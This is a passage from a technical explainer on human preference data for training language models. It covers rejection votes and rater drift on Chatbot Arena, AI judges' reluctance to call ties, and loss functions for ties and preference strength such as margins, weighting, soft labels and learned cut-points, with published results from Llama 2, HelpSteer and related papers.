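In the earlier invented example, answer B's share of the picks fell once raters could reject both answers. Chatbot Arena's overall figures for 2024 show no sign of such a shift, even though many more visitors were rejecting both answers, but changes in individual pairs could have cancelled out. These visitors were also mostly judging quality. People who reject both answers on moral grounds may well have different preferences from other raters, because those who object to helping with a partner's messages are also the most likely to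 value the warning.

### Prompts, models and the website

Rejections can rise even if voters judge answers the same way as before. People may have started asking harder questions, a company may have changed the settings of a supposedly fixed model, or the website may have changed. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility by repeating the analysis on narrower sets of votes or with additional adjustments.

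| Possible cause | Test | Rise per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (main result) | All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 |
| Different prompts | Adjust for language, code, mathematics and seven measures of difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Only easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Changed settings | Only dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 |
| Changed settings | Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
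| Changes to the website | Measure the rise only between the 11 major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Changes to the website | Measure the rise only between all 56 changes to the page | 1.03 |
| A surge of visitors in August 2024 | Leave out the last week | 1.56 |
| A few very active visitors | Leave out the most active 1% | 1.65 |

The answer-length test works because new settings, such as a different hidden instruction, would usually change how much the model writes. The difficulty measures came from one language model, which labelled every prompt against the same criteria, so "complex" meant the same for a 2023 prompt as for a 2024 one.

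Across all 28 versions of the analysis, the rise ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month. It was statistically significant in all but one, which used only frequently repeated prompts and had too few votes to be precise.

Prompts remain the weakest point because the public log contains no text. Researchers can see that a prompt was in Korean and involved code, but not what the user asked. Questions could have become harder in ways the labels don't capture. Chen and colleagues estimate how large such hidden differences would have to be to explain the whole rise. If prompts as a whole can explain only slightly more of the variation in votes than the measured features do, the hidden features would have to matter about 36 times as much as the measured ones. If prompts could explain up to 10% of the variation, the hidden features would have to matter 2.7 times as much. Hidden differences are therefore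 unlikely to explain the entire rise, but they could explain part of it.

### Higher standards or closer reading

The rise in "both are bad" votes also appears within the same voters, so a change in who votes, such as sceptics replacing early enthusiasts, does not fully explain it. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, the chance of "both are bad" on the same pair of models rose by 1.90 points a month. In a much smaller set of 11,642 votes, where the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the estimate is 2.30 points, with a wider margin of error.

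People who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote. Comparing only first recorded votes, Chen and colleagues found that the chance of rejecting a given pair rose by 1.25 points for each month later a person arrived. These visitors had no earlier recorded votes, so their expectations presumably came from other AI products. Visitors who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote, so the effect doesn't seem to come from a brief contrast with a better model.

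However, "the same voter" is approximate, because the log identifies people by a scrambled form of their network address. Two flatmates on one connection would count as one voter, and someone who votes at home and at work would count as two.

If voters click "both are bad" more often, we also can't tell from the votes whether they have raised their standards or are checking the answers more closely. For example, a visitor in 2023 might have accepted an answer because it cited a respectable-looking article. In 2024 the same visitor might open the article, find that it doesn't support the answer's claim, and reject the answer, even though they never considered misleading citations acceptable.

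Search Arena suggests that raters could check answers much more closely than they do. Miroyan and colleagues found that visitors tended to prefer answers with more citations, and that citations irrelevant to the claim (coefficient 0.273) were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported it (0.285). These are correlations from about 800 conversations, so they don't prove that the irrelevant citations won the votes. But if visitors seldom check sources, they would reject more answers if they began checking more often, even if the answers were no worse.

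The difference matters to developers because it affects what older "acceptable" labels mean. If raters have raised their thresholds, those labels reflect a lower standard that raters applied honestly. If raters now check answers more closely, some of the labels are mistakes that a closer look would have caught under the same standard.

The study's explanation for the rise, that better AI has raised people's expectations, is also hard to test with these data. The average quality of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit the data equally well. Visitors to Chatbot Arena chose to compare models, which most users never do. The votes end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising since.

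### Correcting for the drift

A developer may want to train on labels collected over two years. If raters became harsher in that time, an answer they called acceptable in the first year might have failed in the second. The 2024 evidence suggests that this affects picks between two answers less.

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to keep some unchanged models in the comparisons and use them as a fixed reference. They tested it on 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they:

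1. took all the fixed pairs that did not include that model
2. estimated how much harsher verdicts on those pairs had become, month by month
3. subtracted these amounts from the verdicts on the model's own pairs
4. measured whatever trend was left.

Before the correction, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across the 18 models, and the rise was significant for 17 of them. A company tracking each model separately would have thought that nearly all of them were getting worse, though none had changed. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the correction works well on average but can fail for a particular model.

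Suppose a developer finds that raters reject both answers in 15% of an assistant's comparisons in January and 21% in June. If rejections of the reference pairs rise by 5 percentage points over the same months, only the remaining 1 point needs an explanation specific to the assistant.

The correction applies to rates, not to individual labels. It can show that about 5 points of June's rejections reflect a general shift, but not which rejected answers would have passed in January, so it doesn't directly repair a training set. Reference models also receive new prompts each month. Chen and colleagues note that saved prompts with saved answers would be a stricter reference, because they would keep the task constant too.

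Removing drift in raters' standards isn't always right. If people now need more from an assistant, it should meet the current standard. One recommendation is to report the adjusted and unadjusted figures together. The choice is harder for moral judgments. If raters become less tolerant of helping someone read a partner's messages, a developer could treat this as drift to subtract or as a change in moral opinion that the assistant should follow, and comparison with a reference model can't determine which it is.

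Chen and colleagues also recommend using the two-question design described earlier in every comparison. This would give a developer a fairly stable ranking and a dated record of the standard raters were applying.

### AI judges rarely call a tie

Many developers now use a language model for some comparisons because it is faster and cheaper than a person. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge the single-question comparisons from Search Arena. It called 4.25% of them ties, counting those where it found both answers poor. Visitors had chosen "tie" or "both are bad" in 31.9%.

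Some of that gap comes from the instructions. The prompt let GPT-4.1 choose only A, B or a tie, so the model had no way to reject both answers. The model was told to call a tie if the answers cited the same sources and offered nearly identical information, and two different bad answers wouldn't meet that condition. It was also told to begin by explaining why each answer "correctly answers the user question", which assumes that both do. A prompt with an explicit option to reject both might have produced quite different figures.

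GPT-4.1's reluctance to call ties led it to contradict visitors more often. In the 3,475 comparisons where a visitor named a winner, it chose the other answer 1,102 times (32%). Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also tried a method that splits the relevant information into separate facts, scores each answer by how many it contains, and declares a tie when the scores are close. This method contradicted visitors in only 817 comparisons, but it also agreed with them less often about which answer had won, so it avoided some errors by calling ties.

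A developer who replaces raters with an AI judge could therefore lose most of the ties and all of the rejections without noticing, if the judge's picks agree reasonably well with people's. The simplest check is to compare how often people and the judge use each option on the same pairs.

### No rate for moral comparisons

None of these sources reports how often raters reject both answers in moral comparisons. A figure may exist elsewhere, but the large public datasets are not well suited to calculating one. Chatbot Arena's log contains no text, so the moral questions can't be identified. Nvidia filtered out harmful and illegal content before its raters saw the comparisons, which removed many of the cases most likely to provoke a moral objection. Llama 2's 35% is the closest figure, but it measures how often both answers broke Meta's safety rules on prompts written to make that happen.

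Search Arena's public votes could give a rough estimate of how often visitors click "both are bad" on harmful questions. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the questions into categories, and it classed 92 of them as harmful, including a request for ways to cheat in an online test. They report that their fact-based scores contradicted visitors' votes in 9% of these cases, but not how often visitors clicked "both are bad". With only 92 questions, a share of around 11% would have a margin of error of more than 6 percentage points either way.

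Chatbot Arena's figures suggest how misleading such a count could be. "Both are bad" made up 17.1% of all votes on fixed pairs, and 16.6% when Chen and colleagues left out the 5% of votes flagged in the log for a refusal. These shares imply that visitors rejected both answers in roughly 26% of the flagged votes.

So visitors rejected both answers more often when a model had refused to help. Some of them may have voted "both are bad" because they were refused something that no decent assistant should provide. In the messages example, this would be a visitor who wants the instructions and sees two refusals. A developer who took that vote as a moral objection to helping would be wrong, because the visitor wanted the help.

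## Training on ties

A developer whose data contains ties can discard them, count each tie as half a win for both answers, or replace the Bradley-Terry model with one that also assigns a probability to ties.

### Discarding ties

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so many developers train only on pairs with a clear winner. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. For one stage of Llama 3's training, Meta kept pairs in which the chosen answer was "significantly better" or "better" and discarded pairs with similar answers. For Qwen2, Alibaba had the assistant write several answers to each prompt and paired the one its reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest, so near-ties rarely arose. The interface Bai and colleagues used at Anthropic had no tie button, but leaving out the weakest preferences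 has a similar effect to discarding ties.

Discarding ties can remove much of a dataset. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer 100 legal questions, each with six different sets of documents. Another language model labelled the answers, and a fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner, and the rest, about two-thirds, were discarded.

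Leaving out the tie button doesn't keep ties out of the data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes training several reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons. For a substantial number of pairs, the difference in reward, averaged across the models, was close to zero. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, reproduce one such pair, in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average difference was 0.0027, yet the dataset lists one answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

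### Half a win for each answer

Christiano and colleagues kept the Bradley-Terry model and gave each tie a label split evenly between the two clips. If d is A's reward minus B's, the loss for a tie is:

loss = −½ log sigmoid(d) − ½ log sigmoid(−d)

This loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal, so a tie treated this way teaches the reward model to give the two answers the same score. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the loss pushes A's reward down and B's up, with a slope of 0.23 in each direction.

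Christiano and colleagues say that ties are informative as long as they aren't too common. They were discussing Atari games, where a simulated rater often compared two clips in which no points were scored. If nearly every label were a tie, a reward model could fit most of the data by giving every clip the same score.

OpenAI counted each tie as half a win for each answer, both when training the reward model for *WebGPT* and when evaluating the finished system. By this count, raters preferred its best model's answers to human-written ones 56% of the time. That figure could mean 56 wins and 44 losses in every 100 comparisons, or 46 wins, 20 ties and 34 losses. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would show how often raters saw a difference.

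### Formulas that include ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to cover ties decades ago. In 1967, Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges can't perceive very small differences. In their model, a rater declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold, α:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(d − α)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−d − α)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins), where ν = e^α

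The parameter ν sets how readily raters declare ties. At ν = 1 the threshold is zero, nobody declares a tie, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. When two answers have equal rewards, the share of ties is (ν − 1) / (ν + 1), which is one third at ν = 2, half at ν = 3 and two thirds at ν = 5.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement. Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to depend only on the two answers' rewards, however many ties there are. With a = e^(reward of A) and b = e^(reward of B):

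P(A wins) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

The probability that B wins has b in the numerator instead of a. Davidson's ν uses a different scale, on which 0 means no ties and 1 means that equally good answers tie half the time.

Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's. Without ties, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. The table shows what the two extensions predict if equally good answers would tie half the time. It also shows the reward difference a developer would estimate by fitting the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to many such votes.

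| | Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 48% | 39% |
| Tie | 42% | 47% |
| B wins | 11% | 14% |
| Estimated difference if the developer discards ties | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Estimated difference if each tie counts as half a win | 0.77 | 0.50 |

(The Rao-Kupper percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Counting each tie as half a win for each response makes the difference between A and B look too small under both models. Discarding ties estimates the difference correctly if raters behave as Davidson assumed, but exaggerates it if they behave as Rao and Kupper did. A developer could find out which model fits better by showing the tie button to a random half of the raters. A's share of the decisive votes would stay at 73% under Davidson's model but rise to 81% under Rao and Kupper's, because their threshold turns a larger share of B's wins than of A's into ties.

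Liu and colleagues prove that forced choice causes the same shrinkage as half wins if raters follow the Rao-Kupper model and pick at random whenever they would have declared a tie. With ν = 3, a true difference of 1 again becomes 0.77, and the shrinkage never exceeds 0.51. The shrinkage never reverses the order of two answers, but it can still affect the assistant. Training usually weighs gains in reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the penalty counts for more when differences in reward are underestimated.

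### Experiments with the tie formulas

Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested these formulas in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO measures an answer's reward by how much more likely the assistant has become to write it since training began, so raising the reward of a chosen answer means making the assistant more likely to write it.

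Chen and colleagues studied translation from Chinese and French into English, and summaries of Reddit posts. For each sentence, they generated 32 translations and scored them automatically against a reference translation. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For the summaries, they trained a model on all the pairs and then counted the closest pair for each post as a tie. About 15% of the pairs were ties as a result.

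Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better answer as the winner, made the results worse. With either tie formula, the models translated and summarized about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the original model.

The tie formulas also made the models better at recognising ties. Chen and colleagues tested this on new translation pairs, half of them clear and half tied. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs, the model identified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. A model trained with the Rao-Kupper formula on both kinds identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties. Ordinary DPO often produced a confident preference between two translations of almost equal quality.

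Liu and colleagues used Anthropic's public comparison data, which has no ties. In one experiment, they corrected for the shrinkage that forced choice should cause. Two language models compared the resulting assistant with one trained with ordinary DPO, and chose the corrected assistant in 56% and 54% of the comparisons with a winner.

Another experiment used the same two language models to find ties in the data. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labelled 847 as ties and the other 3,553. The models were asked whether the two answers were "equally good", so equally bad pairs could easily have received a "no". Assistants trained with the tie formula did better against ordinary DPO as the share of tied pairs rose, with the clearest win when every pair was a tie.

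That last result doesn't show that training on ties improves an assistant compared with leaving those pairs out. DPO starts with all reward differences at zero, where a tie has no effect, so a model trained only on ties should barely change. Its wins suggest that training on arbitrary winners does harm, which is a good reason not to force a choice.

Neither paper tested ties declared by people. Both cite a lack of suitable data, although in 2021 OpenAI had released the *WebGPT* comparisons, which include ties. A person's tie may also differ from a small gap between automatic scores. For example, a rater who doesn't read Chinese may declare a tie between two Chinese responses even if their scores are far apart.

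A later paper, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), did use human ties. It trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs. Four people judged each pair and could declare a tie or say whether their preferred answer was slightly or significantly better. When most raters had called a tie, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the majority's choices still gave the answer it scored higher an average 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% when the raters agreed on a winner.

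### Ties between answers and ties between models

The tie formulas assume that ties depend mainly on how close two answers are in quality. Votes on Chatbot Arena can partly test this assumption, because the site also uses them to rate the models. When two models draw, the usual method moves their ratings closer together, treating the draw as evidence that they are similarly capable.

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether those adjustments help. They used three sets of votes, covering text, search and images, in which 30 to 40% of the comparisons were draws. Going through the votes in order, they predicted each result from the ratings so far and then updated the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates improved the predictions by roughly 1 to 3% (relative), even though they still had to predict draws. With the Bradley-Terry method on the search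 votes, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from using fewer votes.

A question's difficulty and subjectivity predicted draws better than the models' ratings did. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 questions on both qualities. Draws were more common on the easiest questions (a risk ratio of 1.37) and on the most objective ones (1.35). Draws were almost equally common whether the two models' ratings were close or far apart, and only slightly rarer among the most mismatched 10% of pairs.

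A tie can hide a difference in strength between two models, which is a problem for rating models but less of one for training on individual answers. If a strong and a weak model both correctly name the capital of France, their answers are equally good, and a reward model trained on the tie correctly learns to score them equally.

The results suggest that one value of ν may not suit every prompt. If raters declare ties more readily on easy questions, a formula with a single ν will underestimate differences in quality on those questions. A developer could estimate ν separately for different kinds of prompt.

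Tang and colleagues also count both "tie" and "both are bad" votes as draws, although "both are bad" makes up nearly half of the votes without a winner in Chatbot Arena's larger public log. Draws on easy questions are probably mostly pairs of good answers, while draws on hard ones may include many pairs of bad answers. Analyzing the two kinds of vote separately would show whether ignoring draws helps equally for each.

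### A tie is different from a disagreement

Suppose one answer explains how to read a partner's messages and another declines to help. Two raters strongly prefer the explanation and two strongly prefer the refusal. Four other raters compare two refusals that differ slightly in wording, and all four declare a tie. The first four raters disagree about a moral question, while the other four don't mind which answer the assistant gives.

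With half wins, the two pairs have exactly the same effect on training, because four ties count as two wins for each answer, just as the disagreement does. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas don't fix this if ν is the same for every pair. In the Rao-Kupper formula, the probability of a tie is a constant times the product of the two answers' win probabilities, so one tie changes the rewards as much as one vote for A plus one vote for B. In Davidson's formula, a tie has half that effect. All three methods push the reward difference towards zero for both pairs.

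Zhang and colleagues found disagreements in 39% of MultiPref pairs, after excluding pairs on which the raters expressed only ties or slight preferences. In 11% of all pairs, one rater found the first answer significantly better and another found the second significantly better. Many disagreements were about length or style, but some were moral. In one example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer says there are none while the other lists some.

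A developer who keeps only an average or a majority vote loses this distinction before training begins. Keeping every response isn't enough either if the reward model gives each answer only one number. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model that predicts an average reward for each answer and how much raters' rewards will vary around it. The model predicts a tie when a rater's rewards for the two answers differ by less than 0.5, and a strong preference when they differ by at least 1.5.

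Suppose the average difference is zero for both pairs in the example. If raters' views of the difference have a standard deviation of 0.25, the model predicts about 95% ties, which fits the two refusals. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts about 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, split evenly between the answers, which is closer to the moral disagreement.

On MultiPref, this model predicted individual raters' preferences slightly better than a Bradley-Terry model trained on all the responses (66.4% accuracy compared with 64.8%). It was also better at identifying pairs that raters strongly disagreed about, scoring 0.615 compared with 0.438 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would still miss or misidentify many disagreements, so it can't replace asking several people.

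AI judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed, about as often as when raters agreed on a winner (73%). It did so in 43% of the pairs that most raters had called a tie. When people disagreed about whether complying with a sensitive request was better than refusing, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time. A developer using such a judge would get a fairly consistent preference for complying, even where people disagree on moral grounds.

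### Two good answers or two wrong ones

Suppose a reward model gives two pancake recipes rewards of 3 and 2, and gives the same rewards to two sets of instructions for reading a partner's messages. Raters consider both recipes excellent and both sets of instructions wrong, and mark each pair as a tie.

The two ties have the same effect. Each pushes the higher reward down and the lower one up by the same amount, towards 2.5. The strength of this push, given by the slope, is 0.23 for half wins, 0.37 for Rao-Kupper at ν = 3 and 0.12 for Davidson at ν = 1. With all three methods, it depends only on the difference between the rewards, so the raters' disapproval of the instructions has no effect.

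Ties can still help a reward model apply a moral judgment it has learned from other comparisons. If raters have preferred a refusal over one set of instructions, a tie between that set and a second one can help train the model to score the second below the refusal too.

Discarding ties also loses information about whether the responses were acceptable. In the legal dataset, when the documents didn't contain the answer, Franzone and colleagues preferred a response that said so to one that answered anyway. Under their rule, two unsupported answers tie, and so do two responses that correctly decline to answer, and both pairs drop out of the training data. Their AI judge had already labelled each response as an attempt or an abstention, so they could have preserved the difference by keeping the tied pairs with those labels.

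## Training on preference strength

A tie pulls the rewards of two answers together, while a grade such as "much better" can push them further apart. The ordinary ranking loss doesn't use grades, so a rater's pick of answer B over answer A has the same effect on the reward model whether the rater finds B vastly or marginally better. Developers have tried several ways to make stronger preferences count for more.

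### Llama 2's margin

For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the reward difference before computing the loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(reward of chosen answer − reward of other answer − margin)

The margin depends only on the rater's grade. Meta tried a large set of margins (3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, from strongest to weakest) and a small set (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0). The table shows the effect on a pair in which the chosen answer's reward is already 1 higher than the other's. The slope is how strongly training pushes to widen that gap.

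| Grade | Large margin | Loss | Slope | Small margin | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Better | 2 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 2/3 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Without a margin, a reward difference of 1 fits fairly well, with a loss of 0.31. With a margin of 3, the same difference is 2 too small, so the loss rises to 2.13 and training pushes the two rewards apart more than three times as strongly. The push weakens to 0.27, its strength without the margin, only when the difference reaches 4. The margin isn't a strict minimum, because other examples may pull the two rewards back together.

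A margin also changes what a reward difference means. Suppose 82 of 100 raters call B significantly better and the other 18 call A significantly better. The ordinary loss is smallest at a difference of about 1.5, which corresponds to 82% of raters preferring B under the Bradley-Terry formula. With the large margin, the loss is smallest at a difference of about 4.3, which corresponds to almost 99%, so the reward model would overstate how much the raters agree.

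### What the margin gained

Meta trained versions of its helpfulness reward model with no margin, the small margin and the large margin. It then measured how often each version gave the higher reward to the answer raters had chosen.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
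| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large margin raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on the clearest pairs but lowered it by 0.2 points on the closest ones. On average, either margin raised accuracy by half a point or less. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of its 14 weekly batches for testing. Even if this test used all 14,000, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The differences between the three models are more reliable than that because Meta tested them on the same pairs, but it gives no error bars for the differences.

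As a side effect, the margin also pushed rewards towards two extremes, and the large margin did so more strongly. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the distribution of rewards. For example, if nearly every decent answer scores close to the maximum, an excellent answer can receive only slightly more reward.

Even a developer who leaves grades out of the loss can use them to see where a reward model fails. Meta reported the accuracy of its final models by grade:

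| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model on safety comparisons | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |

At the lowest grade of preference strength, both models did only slightly better than chance. Meta's raters also agreed less often on these pairs. Meta argued that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the assistant.

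The comparison of margins covers only the helpfulness model, so it provides no direct evidence about moral judgments. The safety model's 94.3% accuracy shows that strong preferences about safety were easy to predict, but not whether a margin made them easier to predict.

### Why Llama 3 dropped it

A year later, Meta removed the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the change to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures.

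The explanation is plausible because a large dataset can show the size of a gap without any grades. If answers like B beat answers like A in 95% of comparisons, the ordinary loss already produces a reward difference of about 2.9, close to Llama 2's largest margin. With only a few such comparisons, a rater's "significantly better" may be the only sign that the gap is large.

Meta's filtering may also have contributed, because it left only the two strongest grades in Llama 3's training data, and so little difference in strength for a margin to reflect. The grades still affected training, because Meta used them to choose which pairs to keep. In the messages example, a rater who thinks the warning hardly matters would choose "marginally better", and the filter would remove the pair.

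### Weighting the loss

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by the grade instead of subtracting a margin:

loss = −grade × log sigmoid(reward of chosen answer − reward of other answer)

The grade is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" pair therefore has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" pair. At a reward difference of 1, the slopes for the three grades are 0.27, 0.54 and 0.81.

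Under this loss, strong preferences don't necessarily produce a large gap. If 82 raters call B much better and 18 call A much better, the weights cancel out and the loss is still smallest at a gap of 1.5. If the 18 call A only slightly better, that gap rises to about 2.6, as if B had won by 246 votes to 18.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with the ordinary loss, with margins and with weights. They tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to give the better of two answers a higher score. The overall score is the average of the scores in four categories.

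| Loss | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The margin made no difference overall because a 4.1-point gain on safety offset losses on reasoning and hard chat. The safety tasks ask whether a model prefers a refusal to an answer that complies with an unsafe request, so they come closest to a moral judgment. But Nvidia had filtered out harmful content, so the improvement can't have come from raters grading how much worse it is to help with something harmful.

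The overall advantage of weighting was smaller when training started from a model that had already learned to predict raters' helpfulness scores. The ordinary loss then reached 92.7, the margin 93.0 and weighting 93.7. The starting model scored 93.0 before any training on preferences.

Wang and colleagues also used each loss in DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares an assistant's answers with reference answers, the three assistants had win rates of 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%. With standard errors of about 1.7 points, these are indistinguishable. Using a reward model with a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE raised the win rate to 57.6%, so the choice of training algorithm mattered far more than the direct use of grades. (Grades did contribute indirectly, since that reward model came from the weighted loss.)

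### Soft labels

A soft label turns the grade into a probability p that the chosen answer really is better. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give an example with probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades. The loss splits the pick between the two answers, where d is the chosen answer's reward minus the other's:

loss = −p log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(−d)

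A tie counted as half a win for each answer is the special case p = 0.5.

This loss is smallest when sigmoid(d) equals p, so each grade has its own target reward difference, about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. If the current difference is 1, training on a pair with the strongest grade widens it, while training on a pair with the weakest grade narrows it. A margin only ever widens the difference in favour of the chosen answer.

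### Learned cut-points

A developer who uses margins, weights or soft labels has to decide in advance how much more "much better" is worth than "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues object that these methods don't explain how raters arrive at a grade, and that developers have to retune the numbers whenever the grades change. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, which estimates the boundaries between grades from the data.

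The method resembles the Rao-Kupper model of ties. A rater perceives the difference between two answers with some random error and chooses a grade according to which cut-points the perceived difference exceeds. With a single cut-point on each side of zero, the result is exactly the Rao-Kupper formula. Further cut-points divide the wins into grades. For example:

P("better") = sigmoid(upper cut-point − d) − sigmoid(lower cut-point − d)

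Suppose training places the cut-points at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on each side. The table shows the grades the model would predict for two reward differences.

| Rater's response | d = 1 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer much better | 12% | 73% |
| First answer better | 26% | 19% |
| First answer slightly better | 24% | 5% |
| No difference | 20% | 2% |
| Second answer better, by any amount | 18% | 1% |

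The loss is the negative log probability of the rater's grade. If a rater chooses "slightly better" when the two rewards differ by 4, the loss is about 3.1, and training moves the rewards closer together because that grade is unlikely at such a wide gap.

Training adjusts the rewards and cut-points together, and both can grow indefinitely without a further constraint. Once the model places every training pair between the right cut-points, scaling up all the rewards and cut-points by the same factor lowers the loss again. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty for large cut-points. They also found that the method usually worked better if the cut-points were symmetric around zero, which makes sense when the order of the answers is arbitrary.

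They compared this version with the older methods using three small language models and two Nvidia datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Averaging their published results over the six combinations gives these accuracies on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another test of reward models:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weighted loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
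| Learned cut-points | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Learned cut-points did best on average and had the highest score in 7 of the 12 tests. But each of the older methods came first at least once, and changing the language model often affected the score more than changing the loss.

This table doesn't include the ordinary loss, so it can't show whether using grades was better than ignoring them. Afsharrad and colleagues did compare the two in one combination, where the ordinary model made 433 errors on RewardBench and the one with cut-points made 282. They also report that the average error, measured by how much higher the worse answer scored, became 87% smaller. That figure is less convincing, because the penalty on cut-points may shrink all the rewards, which would automatically make the errors smaller.

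The new model was only moderately good at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. The paper also reports about 85% within one level on validation data. Adding cut-points to a finished reward model worked much worse, predicting the exact grade for at most 16.1% of pairs.

Afsharrad and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the training grades. Moving grades by one level barely affected RewardBench accuracy, even when they moved every grade. They conclude that learned cut-points can compensate for raters' systematic biases. This would help a developer who changes suppliers, although one set of cut-points can't simultaneously fit two groups of raters who use the scale differently. The result could also mean that the exact grade contributes little to accuracy.

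### Prompts with noisier preferences

Raters may be less consistent on some prompts than on others. For instance, they will probably agree more about which of two sums is correct than about which of two poems is more moving. So a grade of "much better" might justify a different-sized training update for each prompt.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give every prompt a scale between 0.5 and 2, with higher values for noisier prompts. They tested two ways of combining it with a margin:

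loss 1 = −log sigmoid(reward difference / scale − margin)

loss 2 = −log sigmoid((reward difference − margin) / scale)

With a margin of 2 and a scale of 2, the reward difference has to reach 4 to meet the margin in the first version. In the second version, it still has to reach only 2, but the loss changes half as fast near that point.

Estimating the scale is difficult because most prompts have only one comparison. In the HelpSteer2-Preference training data, that was true of 6,764 out of 6,765 prompts. A single comparison can't show whether a model's reward difference is small because the answers are similar or because the prompt is noisy. Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimated the scale from features that prompts share:

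1. They divided the prompts into five groups and trained five auxiliary models, each without one of the groups.
2. For each prompt, they used the model that had not seen it to calculate the reward difference between the two answers.
3. They trained a small network to predict a scale from features of the prompt, based on how far these reward differences were from the margins.
4. They fixed the scales and trained the final assistant.

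They caution that a high scale may reflect errors by the auxiliary models as well as uncertainty among raters.

The next table shows how often each assistant beat one trained with ordinary DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, counting ties as half a win. The assistants were versions of Meta's Llama with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Method | Uses grades? | Corrects for length? | Smaller model | Larger model |
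|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin for each grade | Yes | No | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| SimPO | No | Yes | 51.2% | 58.9% |
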